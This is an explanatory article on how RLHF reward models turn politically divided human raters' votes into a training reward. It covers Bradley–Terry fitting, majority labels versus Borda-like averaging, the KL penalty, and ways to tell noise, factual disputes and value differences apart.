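# How reward models should treat human raters who split along partisan lines

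## How raters' choices become a reward, with an example of a divided pool

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a chatbot's possible answers. Developers train it on the judgments of raters, who are people paid to compare answers, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works well when raters want much the same thing, such as a clear summary or working code. On political prompts, raters often divide by party, and the procedure doesn't determine whose judgment should count, so the developer has to decide. The make-up of the rater pool, which is all the raters whose judgments go into one training dataset, can change the finished model's answers. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues trained paired copies of the same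 model on synthetic feedback, one from a pool that was 90 percent Democratic and the other from a pool that was 90 percent Republican. The copies picked different answers on 12 to 41 percent of unseen partisan questions, depending on the model.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected a modest number of human comparisons, fitted a model that predicted them, and used its predictions in place of a person's grades. They considered it far too expensive to have a person grade every answer during training for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method,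 traces the idea to earlier work in economics, philosophy and optimal control.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 adaptation of its GPT-3 model, is an early and well-documented case for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team began by hiring about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the first dataset. Initial training on these demonstrations made the language model respond roughly as an assistant would.

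The developers next sampled several answers from the model for each of about 33,000 further prompts and asked a rater to rank between four and nine of them. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The developers removed the layer that picks the next word, had the model output a single number instead, and trained it on the pairs until it tended to give the higher number to the answer the rater preferred.

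Raters take no part in the last stage. The chatbot writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The judgments of about 40 people thus influenced its answers to questions none of them had seen. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers.

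A chatbot trained only to raise its score would drift towards odd texts that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore penalize it for moving away from the model it started from. They subtract β × log(p_new / p_start) from each answer's score, where p_new is the answer's probability under the chatbot in training, p_start is its probability under the starting model, and β is a number that the developer sets. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β. Averaged over the chatbot's answers, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on texts like those it learned from, and without the penalty the chatbot can collapse into giving one high-scoring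 answer every time.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Votes turn into scores through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

An answer's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

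Fitting the reward model means using the formula in reverse to infer scores from votes. Each recorded choice carries a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the current scores assign to the choice the rater made. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if the preferred answer trails by two. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total penalty. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A to B, the total is lowest when A leads by about 0.85, the gap at which the formula gives A a 70 percent chance of being chosen.

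The formula assumes that each answer has one quality, the same for everybody, and that a rater perceives it with some random error and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. On these assumptions, the 30 raters who chose B wanted the same thing as the other 70 but misjudged the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number for each answer determines them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and choices are independent of one another and of who the rater is. It adds that practice often violates them. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states the assumption about people as all raters being identical and equally noisy. Some of its baselines relax the assumption of equal noise by estimating how consistent each rater is and giving erratic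 raters less weight. They still fit one list of scores to everybody, so they treat a rater as unreliable or contrary if that rater steadily wants the opposite of what most others want.

Because all the responses are scored on one scale, the gaps between their scores also add up. If 70 percent of raters prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C, the formula predicts that 84 percent prefer A to C.

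This picture may not be far wrong for everyday requests. The InstructGPT raters agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent for the groups they had trained on. So most of what the models learned carried over to new raters. But nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing and few were political, and the paper leaves open how such models perform "on inputs where humans disagree about the desired behavior". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because raters judge under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

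How often the chatbot gives each answer depends on β as well as on the size of the gap. Rafailov and colleagues show that if the last stage of training reaches its optimum, the chatbot gives each answer with its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. With the same gap of 0.85 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the trained chatbot picks A over B 70 percent of the time when β is 1, just as the raters did, and more than 99.9 percent of the time when β is 0.1. Actual training only approximates the optimum, but the example shows how a setting that has nothing to do with politics can turn a moderate majority among raters into near-unanimity in the answers.

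Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the chatbot itself to the raters' choices without a separate reward model. It uses β × log(p_new / p_start) as the answer's score. Because DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and the same penalty for moving away from the starting point, a divided pool is as much of a problem for it as for the longer procedure.

### A pool of sixty and forty

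Suppose a pool of 100 raters, 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning, ranks three chatbot answers to a prompt that asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Answer L argues for the raise, answer R argues against it, and answer M sets out both cases without choosing between them. From best to worst, left-leaning raters rank the answers L, M, R, and right-leaning raters rank them R, M, L. Each rater's satisfaction is 1 with their first choice, 0.8 with M and 0 with their last choice.

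| | Satisfaction with L | Satisfaction with M | Satisfaction with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 left-leaning raters | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 40 right-leaning raters | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

When raters compare the answers in pairs, the 60, who rank R last, choose L over R, L over M, and M over R. The 40, who rank L last, make the opposite choice in each pair. Every pair therefore splits 60 to 40, a pattern that no single list of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce exactly.

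This is a purely partisan split, in which a rater's side always predicts the vote. Real pools also include centrists, raters who make mistakes, and people who disagree with their party on wages. The example also depends heavily on the figure of 0.8, which means assuming that both camps find the two-sided answer nearly as good as advocacy for their own view. A rater who thinks one of the two cases is nonsense would rate M much lower.

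The votes don't record how much satisfaction each rater gains. A left-leaning rater gains 0.2 by picking L over M and a full point by picking L over R, yet either choice enters the dataset as one vote. The tallies also don't show that there are two camps. Suppose that in another pool, 30 raters rank the answers L, M, R; 20 rank them L, R, M; 20 rank them M, R, L; and 10 choose each of the three remaining orders. That pool has no significant opposing blocs, but all three of its pairs also split 60 to 40. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when raters differ in their preferences, pairwise votes alone cannot identify how those preferences are distributed, and the developer needs rankings of three or more answers. InstructGPT's raters supplied such rankings, but Ouyang and colleagues broke them into pairs for training and fitted a formula with no term for who the rater was. A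 developer who wants to treat the two camps as distinct groups has to keep that information from the start.

### Stance, accuracy and tone

L and R differ in stance, the position that a model's answers favour on a disputed political question. Stance is separate from accuracy. L might cite a correct figure for the number of workers who would get a raise, and R a correct estimate of the jobs at risk, and they would still take opposite sides. M might get both figures wrong while favouring neither side. Stance is also separate from tone, since L can be courteous, hedged or scornful and still argue for the raise. Raters' votes mix all three, because someone who rejects R over an invented statistic or a sneer casts the same vote as someone who rejects it for its politics.

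Measuring a model's stance on an issue requires many answers. *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of millions of realistic prompts that ask a model for help with writing on political issues, places each response on a five-point scale from support to opposition. To compare models with voters, it then subtracts the share of responses against a position from the share in favour. A chatbot that argued for a higher minimum wage in 60 answers out of 100, against it in 10, and for neither side in 30 would score +0.5. That score describes a leaning on one issue. *IssueBench* emphasizes that calling the leaning partisan also requires outside data on which party's voters hold which view.

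The wording of the prompt matters too. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini and found that requests for writing assistance drew more polarized responses than other kinds of request, largely because the model was doing as the user asked. In the other tasks, a slanted prompt tended to pull the response towards the user's side, but the model's own stance on the topic limited how far. An essay in favour of the raise, written for a user who asked for one, is therefore poor evidence of the model's stance. A neutral question like the one in the example is a better test, but it invites hedged answers, which are harder to place on a scale. InstructGPT's raters used a cruder measure, marking whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment but not which side it took.

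### Four ways to treat the split

A developer with this pool has four main choices, and the chatbot's stance on the minimum wage will depend partly on which one they pick. The first is to follow the majority, either by giving each pair its majority label, the verdict most raters gave, or by fitting one averaged score per answer to everyone's votes. The second is to remove contested items from the training data, meaning every prompt or pair on which raters disagree by more than a set threshold. The third is to use a distributional reward model, which keeps the disagreement by predicting a range of judgments for each answer instead of one score. The developer then decides how to turn that range into a reward. The fourth is to use a jury, a simulated panel of modelled raters on which each side holds a set number of seats regardless of its share of the pool, and reward the answers the panel prefers.

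## Whether a split is noise, a dispute about facts or a difference in values

A 60 to 40 vote between answers L and R looks the same in a dataset whatever caused it. Some raters may have clicked without reading, understood the instructions differently, or liked the shorter answer. Others may disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy, or may agree on the number but disagree about whether low pay matters more than lost work. A developer can average out carelessness, rewrite unclear instructions and look up facts. But if the raters want different things, better data won't remove the split, and the developer has to choose whose wishes to follow.

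### Telling the causes apart

A developer can detect careless and unstable answers by asking the same rater the same question twice. One-off votes can't reveal them, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove for anonymous forced choices in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* For example, three pools of 100 raters could all split 60 to 40 on average for L over R, but for different reasons. In the first, every rater leans slightly towards L and picks it 60 percent of the time. In the second, 60 raters always pick L and 40 always pick R. In the third, 20 raters prefer L, and the other 80 have no opinion but pick at random because they can't abstain.

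Second answers separate them. Let D_diff be the chance that two different raters disagree, and D_same the chance that one rater gives two different answers. Then

D_diff − D_same = τ/2

where τ measures lasting disagreement. It is the variance, across raters, of each rater's average answer, with L counted as +1 and R as −1. Two different raters disagree about 48 percent of the time in every pool. A rater who answers twice switches 48 percent of the time in the pool where everyone leans slightly towards L, never in the pool with two fixed camps, and 40 percent of the time in the pool where most have no opinion. So τ is 0, 0.96 and 0.16 respectively. An option to abstain would expose the 80 raters without an opinion directly.

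The proof assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more consistent than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary votes and up to 64 repeated votes on each question. Preference datasets often have three to five votes per pair, so a developer could probably estimate τ for a class of prompts, such as those about wages, but not for a single pair.

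A rater who always prefers short answers will pass the repeat test, so splits caused by style or unclear tasks need a different check. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends clearer guidelines where raters disagree because of mistakes or vague instructions, and expects disagreement to persist where they have to draw on their own beliefs. The developer can therefore clarify the task, collect new votes and see whether the split shrinks. To test for style, the developer can do the same after giving both answers the same length and layout. Some prompts have two valid readings, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that pooling votes on such prompts determines which reading the model learns from.

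A split is partisan if a rater's party predicts their choice. In the minimum-wage pool, guessing that every rater prefers L to R is right 60 times out of 100, while guessing from each rater's party is right every time. Random clicking can't produce that pattern, and a preference for bullet points is unlikely to.

But party predicts beliefs about facts as well as values. To tell which is behind a split, a developer can ask raters about the facts separately or ask whether their vote depends on them. For example, the developer could ask someone who rejects L because a raise would lead to job losses whether they would still reject it if no jobs were lost. A changed vote suggests a dispute about facts, while an unchanged vote suggests a difference in values. This method can fail because people who have settled on a conclusion can often find another reason for it.

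### A factual question that divides by party

Suppose a user asks what is causing global warming, and one answer names human activity as the main cause while the other names natural changes. Human activity is the correct answer, but party strongly predicts which answer Americans choose. In a May 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans attributed the warming to human activity. The gap has been at least 46 points in every such survey since 2016.

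Some of the partisan gap over what causes climate change may come from how pollsters word the question. Gallup's March 2026 poll offered two causes, human activity or natural changes, and 90 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans chose human activity, according to *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup*, from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American non-profit. NCSE's *Are younger Republicans warming up to climate change?* reports figures of 67 and 35 percent, about half the gap, from another poll that let people answer that both causes matter equally. Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 17 percent did, while only 3 percent of Gallup's respondents expressed no opinion. These polls had different samples, so wording may not explain all of the difference. Still, most raters have to choose between two answers, which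 could make people with middling or uncertain views look like committed partisans.

In the early 2000s, majorities of both parties named human activity as the main cause of global warming, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high*. The question has become partisan since then, although the cause of the warming has not changed.

The question of what to do involves values. In the same Pew Research Center survey, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans said that the federal government was doing too little about climate change. A person can accept that humans are causing climate change and still think that regulation costs too much. If a chatbot's answer states the cause and then calls for faster government action, a rater who votes against it could be rejecting either part. The developer would learn more by asking raters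 to judge the two parts separately.

Treating the factual item as a matter of opinion risks rewarding a wrong answer. If raters voted as Gallup's respondents did, the wrong answer would get the majority label in any pool of Democrats and Republicans that was more than about 65 percent Republican. So the fact that party predicts raters' votes is not enough to show that both sides deserve a share of the reward.

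### What raters disagree about in ordinary preference data

Political disputes are a small part of the disagreement in general-purpose datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two of these datasets in *Diverging Preferences* (2025). MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters scoring each answer from 1 to 5. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. About 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

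To find out why, they read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
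| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |

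Zhang and colleagues don't list politics as a separate source of disagreement. Some political prompts, such as a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, fall under refusals, but most of the disagreement concerns style or prompts that leave too much open. They conclude that most diverging votes reflect individual preferences rather than rater error, because they could see a sensible reason for each side's choice. But they didn't ask the raters again, and some might have chosen differently the second time.

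In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents in several open training sets by political leaning. In the preference data for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they classified 1.88 percent of about 224,000 documents as left-leaning and 0.42 percent as right-leaning, or roughly 5,100 documents in total. The true share of political material is probably higher, because an even-handed text such as answer M would count as neutral, and the classifier missed many slanted articles when they tested it on news.

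The two studies cover different datasets, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If slanted text were as rare in MultiPref as in OLMo 3's data, and raters disagreed about every piece of it, it would account for about 6 percent of the diverging pairs. A developer who applies one rule to all disagreement will therefore mostly be deciding about length and layout. But even a few thousand political items could have a large effect on the model's stance, because it learns how to answer political prompts from few other examples.

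### Votes without an opinion behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no view. The political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many answered almost at random. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same happens when raters judge chatbots. It distinguishes four kinds of answer: non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference; constructed preferences, which the rater makes up on the spot from whatever stands out; measurement artifacts, such as answers from raters who misread the task; and genuine preferences.

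One study compared the scores that individual raters gave to near-identical material on a 100-point scale, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were, 36 percent of these pairs of scores were inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, the rate was 20 percent in the main analysis but 55 percent in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, so the true rate is unclear.

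PRISM also contained 44 cases in which a rater gave inconsistent scores to an identical prompt and answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. These cases are limited evidence about politics because only four of the 44 involved contested values, and none of those four was a non-attitude. The coding also partly determined the result, since the coders largely reserved the non-attitude label for content on which they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference.

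One analysis of PluriHarms compared how much each rater's harm scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Raters with a low ratio of within-theme to random-set variation counted as consistent. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6 percent of prompts.

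There are two reasons to be cautious about that figure. The simulation in the appendix drew five raters per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Some labels were evidently so close to the threshold that any change of panel could change them. The measure of consistency is also debatable, because a rater who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will look less consistent than one who scores the whole theme alike. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting raters who look less consistent produces a better reward model.

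Among 97 PluriHarms raters, political leaning did not predict inconsistency, so at least for harm ratings, screening out inconsistent raters wouldn't obviously remove more people from one side. Noise is also more likely to hide a partisan split than to create one. If a quarter of the raters in each camp of the minimum-wage pool clicked at random, L's 60 votes would fall to about 57 or 58, and party would predict the votes less well.

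Ghafouri and colleagues say these inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, which suggests they aren't just inattention that ordinary quality control would catch. They also argue that repeat tests are affordable, estimating that repeating 5 percent of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. But repeat tests can miss differences in how raters interpret a question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still be perfectly consistent.

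### What the raters' votes are for

Even when a split is about values, what a developer should do with it depends on why the raters' judgments should count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have: extending the designer's judgment, providing evidence, or exercising authority.

The case for extension starts from a designer who has a view of what good answers look like but no time to judge thousands of them, and so hires raters to judge as the designer would. If that is the job, a vote that departs from the designer's view is a mistake, and the designer has no reason to keep it. Coyne counts InstructGPT as an example, since OpenAI preferred applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75 percent of the time. Faced with the minimum-wage split, such a developer would write a policy, for example that M should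 win, and correct raters from both camps who voted otherwise. A majority label would then usually be good enough, because any remaining disagreement is noise about what the policy requires.

The obvious objection is that a handful of employees end up deciding how a chatbot talks to the public about politics, which Coyne describes as a risk of elitism and paternalism. But it is clear who is responsible for the result, and a company has some claim to decide how its product talks. That claim seems stronger for the chatbot's tone than for its stance on an issue like the minimum wage.

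Raters' votes are evidence only if they track a standard that doesn't depend on the developer's wishes. If they do, the developer should give them weight even when they are unwelcome, because ignoring good evidence is irrational. When the standard is a fact, such as the cause of global warming, the developer should choose raters for their knowledge, in this case of climate science, and the balance of parties among them doesn't matter. The standard can also be what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. The developer then needs a representative sample and should preserve a 60–40 split, because the sample is meant to measure how opinion divides.

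The usual defence of majority voting on factual questions is Condorcet's jury theorem: if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right. Raters who take their view from the same party don't err independently, so adding more of them adds little evidence. Using experts doesn't always resolve the disagreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that expert raters disagreed because they worked from different normative frameworks. There may also be no independent standard for judging votes on some questions, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage. A poll can establish what the public wants, but showing that the chatbot should side with the larger group takes a further argument. Coyne accepts that the evidence role doesn't fit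 questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no standard settles.

The authority role is meant for those questions. Its first premise is that people, such as voters, can have standing to decide something because of who they are, whether or not they are right. A single paid rater has no such standing, but a random or representative group might, as long as the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. The group's verdict would then give the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it is mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and recommends this role for political controversies.

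On this view, the pool in the minimum-wage example must first match the population, and the developer shouldn't remove raters for disagreeing. How to count their votes is then a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, and it is easier to accept when people who lose on one issue can win on another. If the same 40 raters vote together and lose on every issue, majority rule is harder to justify, and there is a stronger case for guaranteeing groups some weight.

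Critics can reply that raters work for the developer, which writes their instructions and can ignore their judgments. Coyne answers that governments also create agencies and then let them decide independently. This answer works only if the developer lets the raters decide too. A company that advertises public input while filtering out raters who disagree with its staff would shift the blame without giving up control. It is also unclear which public the raters should represent, since a chatbot may have users in many countries with different parties.

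Factual disputes are the hardest case for giving the public authority over what a chatbot says. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Although the question of who won has a correct answer, he leaves the choice to the public because he thinks refusing raises issues of democratic legitimacy. This would let a representative panel stop a chatbot from stating something true because many people dispute it. A narrower version would let the panel decide what the chatbot says unprompted about climate policy, but would require its answers about the cause of the warming to follow the evidence.

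That division is close to Coyne's main recommendation, which is to replace the single overall verdict with separate judgments of accuracy, tone and political stance, using different raters and instructions for each. Training the chatbot still requires a single reward, so someone has to decide how to weigh a gain in accuracy against a less popular stance. Coyne leaves open whether those weights should come from the designer, the evidence or the public.

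## Majority voting and the single averaged reward

Suppose the developer has checked the minimum-wage pool and concluded that its 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning raters disagree about values rather than facts. The most familiar response is to let the larger camp decide, but developers do this in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some replace the votes on each pair with one majority label and discard the count. Others keep every vote and fit one score per answer to all of them. Both methods rank L first in this pool, but by very different margins, and in a slightly different pool they rank different answers first.

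### Keeping only the majority label

Every pair splits 60 to 40, so the majority labels are L over M, L over R and M over R. These labels omit the 40 dissenting votes and would be the same if the pool had split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats training on human feedback as a kind of election, reports that the developers of many prominent systems keep only the majority label and disregard the minority votes as noise. Such labels rank answers by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests each answer wins, so L scores two, M one and R zero.

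With majority labels, the votes no longer determine how far L's score should lead. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that, for a single pair, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when the gap between the scores equals the log-odds of the vote, which is log(60/40) = 0.41 for a 60–40 split. For a unanimous pair, a larger gap always fits better. Majority labels make every pair look unanimous, so only regularization stops the scores from growing. Regularization is anything that keeps a model from fitting its data exactly, such as ending training early or penalizing large scores.

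DPO, which has no separate reward model, is more exposed to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that if raters always prefer one of two answers, the best-fitting chatbot never gives the other, however large the penalty for departing from the starting model. They think a separate reward model helps in practice because developers regularize it, which keeps the reward gaps between answers finite.

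Majority labels are rarely as one-sided as in the example, because few datasets have 100 votes per pair. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), developers can expect only one vote per pair, or at most a few, in many practical situations. With one vote per pair, keeping the majority label produces the same data as keeping every vote. If the developer draws three raters at random from the 60–40 pool for each pair, L wins the majority label over R 65 percent of the time. With five raters the figure is 68 percent, and it takes about 100 to reach 98 percent. Majority labels from small panels therefore exaggerate the larger camp's lead, but a reward model trained on many similar prompts would still receive some labels that favor the smaller camp's choice.

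### Training one score on every vote

If the developer keeps all the votes, the Bradley–Terry fit gives L a score of about 0.27, M a score of 0 and R a score of −0.27. These scores predict that 57 percent of raters prefer L to M, 57 percent prefer M to R, and 63 percent prefer L to R. The true figure is 60 percent for each pair. The formula can't produce that result because the score gap between L and R is the sum of the other two gaps, so the predicted majority for L over R has to be larger than the other two. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains that when votes don't fit the formula, training finds the closest set of vote shares that the formula can express, measured by KL divergence.

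The 40 right-leaning raters do affect this result. They hold L's lead down, and if the pool were split 51 to 49, L would lead M by only 0.03. Regularization also matters much less. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse a reward model whose training adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, where the developer chooses λ. Applied to the minimum-wage pool, their formula gives these leads for L over M:

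| λ | Lead with majority labels | Lead with all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 2.57 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 4.34 | 0.27 |

As the penalty shrinks, the lead from all votes settles at 0.27, while the lead from majority labels keeps growing. A developer who uses majority labels therefore sets the strength of the chatbot's stance by choosing the penalty, probably without meaning to.

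### How optimization sharpens a small lead

A lead of 0.27 is modest, but the last stage of training can turn it into a near-certain stance. How far it does so depends on β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and training reaches its optimum, the chatbot gives them at these rates:

| Pool (left–right) | β | L | M | R |
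|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 1 | 42.7% | 32.5% | 24.8% |
| 60–40 | 0.1 | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| 51–49 | 0.1 | 42.5% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| 40–60 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 93.4% |

When β is 0.1, replacing 20 left-leaning raters with 20 right-leaning ones takes the chatbot from arguing for the raise 93 percent of the time to arguing against it 93 percent of the time. When β is 1, the same replacement would only reduce how often it argues for the raise from 43 to 25 percent. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with both of these values and with 0.5.

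Xiao and colleagues point out that without any penalty, a chatbot that maximizes its reward always gives whichever of two answers most raters prefer, even if the majority is only 51 percent. They call the loss of minority preferences "preference collapse", and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that it falls hardest on groups already underrepresented in the data.

The starting model also matters. Suppose it gives M 80 percent of the time and L and R 10 percent each. With the 60–40 pool, the trained chatbot would give M 79 percent of the time when β is 1, but L 65 percent of the time when β is 0.1. A starting model that hedges can hide the pool's leaning until the developer weakens the penalty. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the starting models mostly gave one answer a much higher probability than the other, while the reward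 models' preferences were more even. They suspect that the starting models' probabilities were so uneven partly because longer texts have much lower probabilities. Since L, M and R each stand for many possible texts, the percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast for any real chatbot.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to exp(r), where r is its score. In the example, the shares would be 43, 33 and 25 percent regardless of the starting model. The plain version made OPT-1.3B produce poor text, because it also gave weight to meaningless strings. A version that rewards variety only among plausible texts brought the models 29 to 41 percent closer to their reward models' preferences than standard training did. But a user who asks once about the minimum wage still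 gets one answer, so a chatbot that argues against the raise in a quarter of its conversations reflects the pool of raters only on average.

### Why a single score amounts to a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting one Bradley–Terry score to a mixed population ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. L beats both M and R with 60 percent of the vote, so its count is 0.6. M gets 40 percent against L and 60 percent against R, which averages to 0.5, and R's count is 0.4. The older version of the rule gives each rater's first choice two points and the second choice one, and it yields the same order, with 120 points for L, 100 for M and 80 for R.

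The theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn evenly from the available answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Under the fitted scores, L beats M 57 percent of the time and R 63 percent, which averages to the 60 percent that L actually gets. An answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score, because the predicted rate rises with the score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same order.

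Borda counts and majority labels agree in the minimum-wage pool, but they can disagree if the rankings change. Suppose the right-leaning raters think R is badly argued and rank the answers M, R, L, while the left-leaning raters still rank them L, M, R. L beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so majority labels put it first. But M now beats R unanimously, which raises M's Borda count to 0.7, against 0.6 for L. A reward model trained on every vote scores M about 0.3 higher than L and predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer M to L, although 60 percent prefer L. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each answer, it would end up giving M about 95 percent of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known failing of Borda-like training that it can pass over an answer that beats every other answer head to head.

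Whether that is a failing depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrow majority support, and as marking down polarizing ones. Many people would welcome that in a chatbot that discusses politics. Critics complain that it favours bland answers. The effect is limited, since L wins in the original pool even though 40 of the 100 raters rank it last.

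The outcome also depends on which answers the developer samples. In the pool that rejects R, M ranks first because every rater prefers it to R. If fewer than a fifth of the sampled answers resemble R, L overtakes M even though no rater has changed their mind. This could happen if the starting model seldom argues against the raise, or if it produces many paraphrases of the same answer, since each paraphrase counts as a separate rival.

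Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each response option, then varied how often each option came up for comparison. The Borda ranking changed on 306 questions, including a change in the top option on 136. The options were survey responses, such as how likely people were to consider buying an electric car, so the rate for chatbot answers could be quite different. The problem would remain even with unlimited votes.

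### When the votes pick the less satisfying answer

Under the satisfaction figures assumed for the minimum-wage pool, answer M has the highest average satisfaction at 0.8, followed by L at 0.6 and R at 0.4. Yet majority labels and a single averaged score both select L. A chatbot that gave the three answers equally often would average 0.60. Training it on all the votes would raise that only to 0.62 when β is 1 and to 0.61 when β is 0.1.

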